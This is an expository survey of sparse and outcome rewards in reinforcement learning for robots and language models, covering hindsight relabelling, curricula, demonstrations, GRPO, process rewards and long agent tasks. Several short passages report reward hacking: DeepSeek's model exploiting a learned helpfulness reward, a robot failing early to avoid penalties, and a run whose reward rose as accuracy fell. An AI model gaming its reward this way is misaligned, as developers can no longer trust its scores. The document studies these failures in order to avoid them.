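They also trained policies with a guiding reward on the two arms. The minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than these and stayed on the target slightly longer, so most of the large advantage they had in simulation disappeared.

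These results show that a robot can learn from images with a reward of −1 per step, which many people had thought impractical. They are weaker evidence for the threshold. Every robot passed 10 successes at some time limit, and the researchers report no training on a task that fell well short, so a rule that predicted success for every task would have done equally well on these four.

The designer can also change the hit rate by changing the success test. If the sticky note had to fill only 10% of the image, Create would succeed more often by chance, but it would learn to stop further away. The hit rate is useful only if the designer would accept what the test counts as success.

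### What each result implies

If the untrained policy passes the threshold and every seed learns the task, the designer can use the sparse reward alone. A shaping reward might still save training time, as it did on Reacher and in the crystal task, but the designer would have to weigh the time saved against the work of writing the shaping reward and the risk of changing the optimal policy.

Training can fail even when the untrained policy often succeeds. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) used a version of Reacher that gives a reward of 100 for each successful reach and nothing otherwise. When they stopped resetting the arm every 50 steps, most of 10 runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often stopped moving or sat against its joint limit for long periods because the agent's early value estimates made it commit to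 a few actions, so it explored less than a random policy would have. In simulation, either adding a normalization step to the value network or making the actions more random whenever performance stalled restored learning.

It therefore helps to keep measuring the success rate after training starts. If it falls below the untrained policy's rate, the designer should check exploration and resets before attributing the drop to the reward.

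A low hit rate usually means slow learning. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) mathematically solved a simple model in which an agent has to end each episode near a target. Its learning time depends on the probability of doing so, which they call the hitting probability. They measure distance in units that combine the target's size with the spread of the agent's random exploration. If the agent's average endpoint starts four units from the target instead of three, the hitting probability is about 33 times lower and learning takes about 15 times longer. Splitting the episode into more steps does not add to this delay. The model is far simpler than a real robot task, and the slowdown is much milder when the target's position varies a lot with something the agent can observe.

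But slow learning may still be practical. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Before training, the researchers calculated how many groups in the whole run should contain at least one successful switch. Runs with about 10 expected groups of this kind had a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch, those with 35 had even odds, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance.

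When successful switches were rare enough, none of 30 runs learned to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 did, almost exactly as predicted from the count of successes. This suggests estimating how many successes to expect over the whole training budget, as well as the success rate. An agent that succeeds twice per 20,000 steps will succeed about 100 times in a million steps even if it never improves.

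The hit rate can also underestimate the chance of learning from the sparse reward, because some algorithms explore much better than the untrained policy. In the corridor with resets and the goal 20 moves away, the untrained policy would almost certainly never reach the goal in 20,000 steps, yet Q-learning with −1 per step soon does. The choice of deep learning algorithm matters too. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on text mazes, two standard methods did not learn reliably from policies that rarely succeeded, while its own method did better. The differences narrowed when the starting policy succeeded more often.

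If some seeds learn the task and others do not, the agent is probably near its threshold. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues examined 210 runs, of which 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine test rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some but not all. If each seed has a 50% chance of learning the task, a designer who trains a single agent is equally likely to conclude that the sparse reward is hopeless or that it is fine. With five seeds, the chance that all of them give the same result falls to about 6%.

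Each of those seeds needs the full training budget. When the researchers gave each seed a single long run, 9 of 10 succeeded. When they split the same budget into eight short runs and counted a seed as successful if any of the eight succeeded, only 3 of 10 did. If an agent has not yet learned the task, continuing the run is usually better than starting again.

A count of zero is the least informative result. With no successes in 20,000 steps, the true rate is probably below three, but it could be one or it could be one in a billion. If a longer count and different time limits still give nothing, training on the sparse reward is unlikely to work. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) shows the pattern in robot policies that first learned from demonstrations and then trained on a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

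| Demonstrations per task | Average success before reinforcement learning | Average success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

However, the starting rate is a poor guide across different tasks. On another set of long tasks in the same study, a policy that started at 17.3% reached 91.7%.

A dense reward may also fail when the count is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a language model a path-finding task that it never solved. Two of their methods reward each step by how much it raises the estimated chance of success. When no attempt from any step succeeded, those estimates were all zero, and so was the extra reward. One of the methods can use a stronger model to estimate the chance instead. This produced a signal, but the original model still learned nothing useful. Adding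 easier versions of the task to the training set worked without any change to the sparse reward or the algorithm.

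## Making a sparse reward work without adding to it

If an agent never succeeds, the designer can keep the sparse reward unchanged and change the agent's experience so that it includes some successes.

### Counting a failure as a success at another goal

Even when an agent misses its goal, the episode still shows how to reach the state where it ended. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea. The policy takes the goal as an extra input, so one network can learn to reach many goals. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal the agent did reach and the reward recalculated for that goal.

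Suppose an agent in the six-cell corridor is aiming for cell 5. It gets 0 for a move that ends in the goal cell and −1 for any other move. It moves right, right, left and right, and runs out of time in cell 2.

| Move | Reward with goal 5 | Reward with goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 |

The new goal lets the agent learn that moving right from cell 1 reaches cell 2, whereas every move looks equally bad under the original goal. The relabelled steps are valid experience because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen by a different policy, which Q-learning and SAC can do but PPO cannot.

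Knowing how to reach cell 2 helps the agent reach cell 5 only if the network generalises between goals. A table with separate entries for each goal would still contain nothing about cell 5, but a network may learn to move right whenever the goal is to the right, and the agent then gets further on its next attempt.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of bits that the agent had to turn into a target pattern, flipping one bit at a time. DQN alone solved the task with up to 13 bits, and relabelling raised that to 50, which allows about 10¹⁵ possible patterns. They then used DDPG, which learns from stored experience as SAC does, to train a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG solved none of these tasks without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it. The best results came from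 replaying each step with four or eight goals that the agent reached later in the same episode. Using more than eight worked less well because too little of the stored experience concerned the real goal.

Relabelling fails when the agent's attempts all end in much the same place. If the gripper never moves the box, every new goal is the spot where the box already was. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train the lifting task at first, so they started half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that putting some targets on the table also worked. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without those starts, relabelling always failed. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) adds that relabelling fails when the real goal is too far away to reach by random exploration.

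Relabelling can also make an action with random outcomes look safer than it is. If a jump reaches a ledge half the time, relabelling turns the misses into successes at reaching the floor, so the relabelled data for the ledge goal includes only the jumps that reached it.

### Sparse and shaped rewards compared

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried replacing the sparse reward with several based on distance:

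r = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p

Here g is the target, and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the step. The agent loses reward for the remaining distance when λ = 0 and earns reward for reducing that distance when λ = 1. DDPG failed on all three tasks with every version of this reward tested, with or without relabelling. Neither rescaling the distances nor rewarding the gripper for approaching the object helped.

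They suggest two reasons. One is that the shaped reward differs greatly from the success criterion, which is only whether the object is close enough to the target at the end. The other is that the shaped reward penalises clumsy attempts, and some of their agents learned not to touch the box at all.

For example, suppose the box is 10 cm from the target and a knock from the agent is equally likely to move it 5 cm closer or 5 cm further away. The squared distance is 100 if the agent leaves the box alone. After a knock it is 25 or 225, an average of 125, so the agent does better by not touching the box. Under the sparse reward, the agent gets the same reward for a bad knock as for doing nothing.

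This result is nine years old and applies to simple distance rewards used in place of the task reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that successful manipulation work at the time used more complicated shaping. *RoboBallet* (2025), which trains several robot arms to share a set of reaching tasks, used relabelling because it was simpler than a well-tuned shaped reward and did about as well. Relabelling remains common in research on sparse-reward manipulation. For example, *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) used it for every algorithm in a comparison on such tasks.

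### Learning from one distant goal

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) went further and gave the agent a single observation of the goal and no reward. The experiments used three simulated robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded on any of the arm tasks in 75 million steps, or in the maze in 40 million.

Their agent learns to predict which states tend to follow which actions. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a list ψ(s_f). Training raises the inner product of the two lists when that state came later in the same episode, and lowers it for states taken from elsewhere. The policy then favours actions whose φ(s, a) has the largest inner product with ψ of the goal. The agent aims for the one hard goal in every episode, although its training updates also use other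 states as goals.

| Task | Average number of attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Navigate a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg | 15,895 |

The agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up, all before its first success. It did better than a version that practised on a range of easier goals chosen by people. SAC rarely reached the goal, whether it had a sparse reward, a sparse reward with relabelling or a dense reward. The dense-reward agent collected more reward as it trained, but still seldom succeeded. Because SAC is a different algorithm, these results do not show that the dense reward caused the poor performance.

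A follow-up, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025), explains why the agent explores. At the start, ψ is almost the same for every state, so every state resembles the goal. Training makes the states visited in failed attempts less like the goal, so the agent tries others. After a success, the states along that route become more like the goal again. This resembles starting Q-learning with estimates that are too high. A version with tables instead of neural networks explored the same way.

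These results are an important exception to the advice that a goal-hit rate of zero makes learning from the sparse reward unlikely. But the single-goal method needs a goal that one observation can specify, and most of the evidence for it comes from simulated manipulation. When Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze, the agent headed toward it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

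### Starting near the goal

The designer can also start episodes where success is likely and move the start back as the agent learns. In the corridor with resets, if the goal is 20 moves from cell 0, the agent can start one move from the goal, with each attempt ending at the first wrong move. Half the attempts succeed, and with Q-learning the agent needs only one success to learn the right move from that cell. The designer then moves the start back one cell, so the agent has only one new move to find. Learning the whole route takes about 230 steps on average, compared with 2.1 million just to find the goal from cell 0.

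This requires a way to put the agent in chosen states, which is easy in most simulators but often slow on a robot. The designer must also know some states near the goal from which success is possible. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, did this by hand. To train a robot to fasten a zip tie, they first started episodes with the robot already holding both ends, and had it practise the whole task only later. Success rates on the whole task were lower, partly because the robot made mistakes before it reached the hard part. A policy that has practised only from tidy starting positions may fail from the positions it reaches on its own.

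### Making the environment easier

Designers can also change how the training environment behaves, then test the agent in the original one. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev et al., 2020) describes a hunting game that rewards the agent only for catching a deer. In the easier version, some deer walk towards the agent. Once it has caught those, only deer that run away are left, so the task gets harder without the designer setting a schedule.

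Randomness in the environment can also help. Without resets, agents in these games often got stuck in corners. When the deer moved at random more often, the agents met a wider range of situations and did better in the original game, even compared with agents that were reset regularly in the less random version.

The agent may learn a behavior that works only in the easier environment, such as standing still and waiting for deer. The agent must therefore still be tested in the original environment.

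In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) measured how much common robot benchmarks depend on such aids. They removed one aid at a time during training and tested every policy in an environment with none.

| Training set-up | Score, robot hand | Score, humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| All aids in place | 38,777 | 7,554 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 |
| Every episode starts in the same state | 0 | 5,735 |
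| Failed episodes do not end early | 0 | 705 |
| Policy sets motor torques directly | 21,530 | 67 |

For the humanoid, changing to a sparse reward lowered the score by about 31%, while removing the controller that turns the policy's outputs into motor torques lowered it by 99%. If a sparse reward fails, another part of the task's design may need fixing first. But choosing good actions, starting states and ending rules takes expert work, which Park and colleagues regard as the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on new robot tasks.

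### Demonstrations and pretrained policies

Demonstrations put successes in the data from the start. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined demonstrations with human corrections in a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, they trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images, which took about five minutes to collect. They then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and started training on the robot, with a person taking over when it got stuck. Half of each training batch came from the demonstrations and corrections.

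| Task | Imitation alone | HIL-SERL | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 26% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 8% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 2% | 100% | 6 |

The imitation policies had the same amount of human data, so the difference came from practice with the reward. Grasping tasks also had a small penalty for using the gripper, so their reward was not purely sparse. Luo and colleagues warn that corrections can do harm when a person repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, because the algorithm then overestimates the value of the states where the person stepped in.

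HIL-SERL failed to learn some tasks in later tests. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL failed on both of the paper's cable-handling tasks, and Xu and colleagues found that it could not learn to plug in an Ethernet cable. Their robot acts 50 times a second, so the reward for success has to propagate back through hundreds of steps. This is a credit assignment problem, which more successes alone may not solve.

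Xu and colleagues start with a large policy pretrained on many tasks and fine-tune it on one to ten hours of demonstrations of the new task. A small network then learns to adjust the large policy's actions in groups of ten, so the reward has to be traced back through only a tenth as many decisions. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure. The robot practiced each task for between 15 minutes and five hours. Success on a difficult screw-driving task rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, where the starting policy was already reliable, half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

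*π\*0.6* (2025) trains robots with a similar reward of −1 per step, 0 on success and a large penalty on failure. The penalty closes the trapdoor loophole, in which a robot fails early to avoid further −1s. Xu and colleagues report that this training more than doubled the rate of successful completions on long tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. *Value as Memory* (2026) reports a 32.8% gain in success from letting robots practise with sparse rewards, compared with the same amount of training on data collected beforehand. Like the minimum-time results on four robots, these results make it hard to argue that real robots generally need dense rewards.

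Practice can also carry over to new tasks. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a policy that succeeded on about 30% of simulated picking tasks and gave it ten rounds of practice, with 20 attempts at each task per round. Practising on many tasks raised success by up to 58 percentage points in unseen rooms and 39 points on unseen objects. Practising on only one task made the policy worse at picking up other objects.

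All these pretrained policies could already do the task sometimes. This also matters for language models. In tests by Prakash and Buvanesh, four methods that had failed when the model started with a success rate of zero all worked when it started at about 20%.

### Playing against an equal

A beginner at Go who plays a champion loses every game and learns little from the results. A beginner who plays a copy of itself wins about half. If the chance of winning is p, the result of a game carries

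−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.08 when p is 0.01. As the agent improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games even.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go starting from random play, with the result of each game as its only reward. It got no credit for capturing stones or holding territory. Its search through possible moves also helped it learn. It later won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

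Self-play needs a contest in which the agent can play both sides. The designer also needs a measure of progress other than the agent's win rate against itself, because that stays at half however good the agent is. Games against older versions help, but the old and new versions can share a weakness that neither exploits.

Most robot tasks have no opponent. *Competitive Experience Replay* (Liu, Trott and colleagues, 2019) creates one by training two agents on the same task. When the first agent visits a state close to one the second has visited, the first loses 1 point and the second gains 1. This pushes the first agent to explore elsewhere. Combined with relabelling, the method improved results on simulated mazes and on robot tasks where relabelling alone had not already succeeded. Unlike ordinary self-play, it changes the task reward during training.

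### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus also adds reward, but for exploration instead of progress. A common form is α/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The designer need not know where the goal is, and the bonus fades as the agent explores. While it lasts, the agent maximises the task reward plus the bonus, so it may choose an unfamiliar state over the goal.

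Such bonuses work best when there are few states to explore. The corridor with resets has only 21 cells when the goal is 20 moves away, so a bonus would soon draw the agent to the far end. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion patterns, and an agent could collect novelty bonuses there for years without finding the right one. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried 44 combinations of bonus size and grid spacing on their robot tasks. With the best combination, the agent made only some progress on the sliding task and none on the other two.

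### What the designer has to supply

| Approach | Main cost for each new task |
|---|---|
| Relabelling | A rule that identifies which goal a state achieves |
| One distant goal | An observation of the goal |
| Starting near the goal | A way to reset to chosen states |
| Easier environment | Control over the environment and a sense of what makes the task hard |
| Demonstrations | From a few minutes to ten hours of recording, and often a person present during training |
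| Self-play | A contest with a clear result |
| Novelty bonus | A way to measure novelty, and tuning |
| Shaped reward | A measure of progress at most steps, and weights for its terms |

A shaped reward can be the easiest of these to implement in a simulator, where the program already knows every object's position and a distance term takes one line of code. On a real robot, measuring that distance may require extra sensors or a vision system. Harder tasks also need more terms. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a brick-stacking reward with five terms that its designers had to weight carefully. Luo and colleagues avoided shaping for similar reasons and considered it infeasible for some of their tasks.

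The approaches also differ in the effect of a designer's mistake. A poor choice of starting states or demonstrations usually wastes training time, but the task reward still ranks the finished behaviours correctly. A mistake in a shaped reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal, and more training then makes the agent better at it. A sparse reward avoids this only if its success test is right. In the *Res-HIL* comparison, HIL-SERL scored 84% on a lid-insertion task. It would have scored 100% if the researchers had counted as successes the trials in which it pushed the lid through the opening without following the required sequence.

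## Outcome rewards in language-model training

A language model learning to solve maths problems can write thousands of words before it receives a single reward. The state is the question plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while process rewards also score the intermediate steps.

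*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and learned from rewards for correct final answers and for format. Its responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

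This worked because the model already solved about one problem in six at the start, whereas a policy that chose tokens at random would practically never write a correct solution. The model had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code, so most of the exploration was over before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. But a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained for mathematics did learn, reaching 22.3% on AIME compared with 7.9% for its makers' own instruction-tuned version, so size is not the whole explanation.

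### Group-based policy optimisation

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. Take a question and let the current model write G responses. R1-Zero wrote 16.
2. Give each response a reward r, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group by calculating its advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
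4. Make every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and a penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference copy.

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage is 2.65, and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.38.

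Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces mistaken steps in responses that end correctly. These errors in credit average out only over many responses, and R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million. But the reward reaches the first token immediately, whereas one-step Q-learning would have to propagate it back one token at a time.

The main alternative, PPO, normally trains a second network to estimate the value of a partial response, which is hard when the model may later revise what it has written. In DeepSeek's test on maths problems, PPO with a common setting, λ = 0.95, did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ = 1 it did almost as well. Lower values of λ make PPO rely more on the second network's estimates, while at λ = 1 it uses the whole return and needs the estimates only as a baseline. PPO's worse result at 0.95 was therefore probably due to errors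 in those estimates.

### Groups that teach nothing

When all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If each response succeeds with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The share of useful groups is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | Useful groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
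|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

Larger groups are no more efficient on very hard questions. At p = 0.001, groups of 64 take eight times as much compute as groups of 8 and are useful about eight times as often.

A group of responses can produce a useful update even if few of them are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of the update is √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G responses are correct. In a group of eight, one correct response gives a strength of 0.33, and four give the maximum of 0.5.

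The formula applies to each question separately, so an average success rate can be misleading. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average is 50% but no group is useful. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, measured the share of useful groups on maths problems with groups of eight, and found 45.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

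In a run that *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses, the proportion of steps with no difference in reward rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. One cause is that questions the model has mastered produce groups with no failures. Imitating worked solutions for too long can instead lead to groups with no successes. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that had gone through its examples 5.8 times and then fell to a 2% success rate during reinforcement learning. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no successes and so provide no learning signal.

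The simplest remedy is to discard these groups and draw more questions until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) calls this dynamic sampling. Adding it to GRPO after four other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 42 to 50. Ellison and colleagues found a smaller gain for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 37.7% to 38.5% across several maths tests.

Their own method reached 39.5%. It makes a short trial run and then favours questions that the model is starting to solve. The main run matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy after 68.5% of the training, but the trial run used 14.7% as many responses as a full run, so the net saving was about a sixth.

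### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran the submission on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* gives several reasons for not adding a process reward model, which is a network trained to score each step:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to collect at scale.
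- The policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to fix them costs more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek saw a model exploit a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage. The reward model judged whole answers, so this is only indirect evidence about scoring individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek also says its own failures with process rewards do not show that such rewards cannot work.

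### The case for process rewards

An outcome reward treats a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning the same as one reached by sound reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on outcome feedback with reward models trained on feedback for each step, by having each choose the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The model trained on step feedback chose better, regardless of the amount of training data. Some of its advantage over training with answer checks came from solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Outcome feedback worked better when a large reward model judged the whole solution instead of an answer check, but still not as well as step feedback.

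This evidence concerns choosing between finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing to raise its score, so it has far more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The two results are compatible, since DeepSeek also found process reward models useful for ranking responses.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. If that chance is 30% before a step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2. A separate policy, called the prover, estimates these chances by trying to finish the solution. When the model searched for answers at test time, search guided by these rewards was over 8% more accurate than search guided by an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

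The choice of prover strongly affects how easily we can tell a better step from a worse one. One option is to let the model try four times and count a success if any attempt works. If one step leaves the model with a 5% chance of success and another leaves 10%, four attempts raise those chances to 18.5% and 34.4%, which makes the difference much easier to detect. But if the steps leave 60% and 80%, four attempts raise the chances to 97.4% and 99.8%, and the difference almost disappears.

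Estimating these chances also takes a lot of computation. Prakash and Buvanesh tested VinePPO, which has the current model finish each partial solution three times. On an easy path-finding task, it needed fewer training iterations than a variant of GRPO, but each iteration took about five times as long.

### When outcome rewards need little more data

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examine how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each episode rather than a reward for every step. On half of a set of recorded episodes, they fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. They then use this function to label the steps in the other half, on which they can run any algorithm that requires step rewards.

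For any policy, the resulting error in its estimated return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy takes that action in that state to how often the pair appears in the recorded data. If C stays the same, doubling the episode length requires about eight times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

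The error does not grow exponentially, which is surprising because a fitted reward could be too high on one step and too low on the next while the total stayed correct. The proof relies on different episodes passing through the same states. What happens after a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so later errors cannot reliably cancel earlier ones that vary from episode to episode. The totals would then be wrong, and the errors would be detectable in the fit.

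Earlier analyses required data that covered whole episodes. Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices at random and passes through the same states whatever it chooses. Any particular sequence of choices appears about once in a million episodes, but each individual choice appears in half of them, so the coverage coefficient C is only 2.

The theorem has two main assumptions: the true step reward must be among the functions considered, and the data must cover the states and actions that good policies use. The second is hard to satisfy when a model writes token by token. The state contains all the text so far, so two responses share no states after they first differ. Jia and colleagues, analysing a related training method, note that the coverage ratio is then essentially the one for whole episodes. The theorem is therefore more reassuring for robots and board games than for language models.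 GRPO also doesn't fit step rewards in this way, so the theorem's bound does not describe its efficiency.

Jia and colleagues also compare two ways of turning outcomes into step rewards. For example, a model chooses between methods a and b. Method b leads to the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the model does next. Method a always leads to the right answer if the model continues with x, and never does if it continues with y. The estimates come from a policy that makes every choice at random.

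| Choices | Chance of a correct answer | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then x | 100% | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| a, then y | 0% | 0.5 | −0.65 |
| b, then either | 80% | 1.6 | 0.15 |

Rewarding each step by its Q-value favours b, because b has a high Q-value at both steps. The advantage subtracts the value of the state before the step, so it counts only the change. Summed over the steps, the advantages always equal the true return minus a constant (0.65 here), so the ranking does not change. This holds for the exact advantages of any policy, even a poor one. *Rewarding Progress* uses rewards of this kind, which also have the form of potential-based shaping.

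### Starting from zero successes

In Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiments, such estimates did not help a model that never succeeded, even when a stronger model supplied them. The task was to find a route in a graph with 10 branches of 10 nodes each. The two stronger models solved 65% and 85% of the problems and gave informative step rewards about half the time, but the trained model's responses often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the trained model for their estimates to be useful.

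Whether easier graphs helped depended on which ones the researchers mixed in:

| Easier graphs in the training data | Did the model learn the hard task? |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

With only two branches, the model learned to try two and then commit to an answer. When each branch had two nodes, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the data. Mixing all the available difficulties is the practical choice, since the designer doesn't have to know which one will help. However, these results come from a single artificial task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

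A model can also learn from a stronger model's worked solutions. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. Another model of the same size, trained only to imitate R1's responses, scored 72.6%.

A reward of zero may also come from a bug. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, recommends checking the program that extracts the answer, the format reward and the variation within groups. If the task is too hard, Verma recommends fine-tuning on examples first and then giving partial credit. For a programming task, partial credit could be the fraction of tests passed. Partial credit is a form of shaping, and it can produce useful groups even when no response passes every test.

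### Format and length rewards

Most of the shaping in R1-Zero's reward was for format. The model received a reward for putting its reasoning between special tags, with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. The format reward also makes rewards differ within groups where every answer is wrong. If seven of eight wrong responses use the tags, each of the seven has an advantage of 0.38 and the other has −2.65, so GRPO makes the seven more likely. Reducing the weight of the format reward does not change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The effect disappears once the model always uses the tags.

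R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left maths performance about the same, but slightly reduced performance on code. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning. If readability is part of what the designer wants, the reward is part of the task, not shaping.

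Length is harder to handle because training needs a limit on it, and a response that reaches the limit usually counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. *DAPO* reports that ignoring these truncated responses raised the AIME score from 30 to 36. After one other change brought the score to 38, adding a gradual length penalty raised it to 41. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

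The algorithm can also affect length without any explicit reward for it. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty at every token for departing from the original model, which can discourage long responses. The original GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, so each token of a long wrong response is corrected less than a token of a short one. *DAPO* found that this let responses grow unhealthily long, and weighted all tokens equally instead.

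Several small rewards can together outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy is to make the smaller rewards depend on correctness, so that a wrong answer gains little from them.

### Long agent tasks

The reward is sparsest when a model works as an agent, searching the web or editing code over many turns. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting each step right and one mistake ruins the task:

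| Steps | Chance of success | Useful groups, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so their chances may fall more slowly. But even when an attempt succeeds, the outcome reward does not show which of the hundred steps mattered. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls this the field's central technical problem.

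Much recent work tries to get step-level credit from the final outcome without training a separate process reward model. *GraphHCA* (2026) compares the chance of success after a step with the chance before it. If a step raises the chance from 20% to 40%, the ratio is 2, so the step is twice as common in successful attempts as in attempts overall. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, based on the model's uncertainty at that step. It had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on simulated household and shopping tasks, with almost no extra computation.

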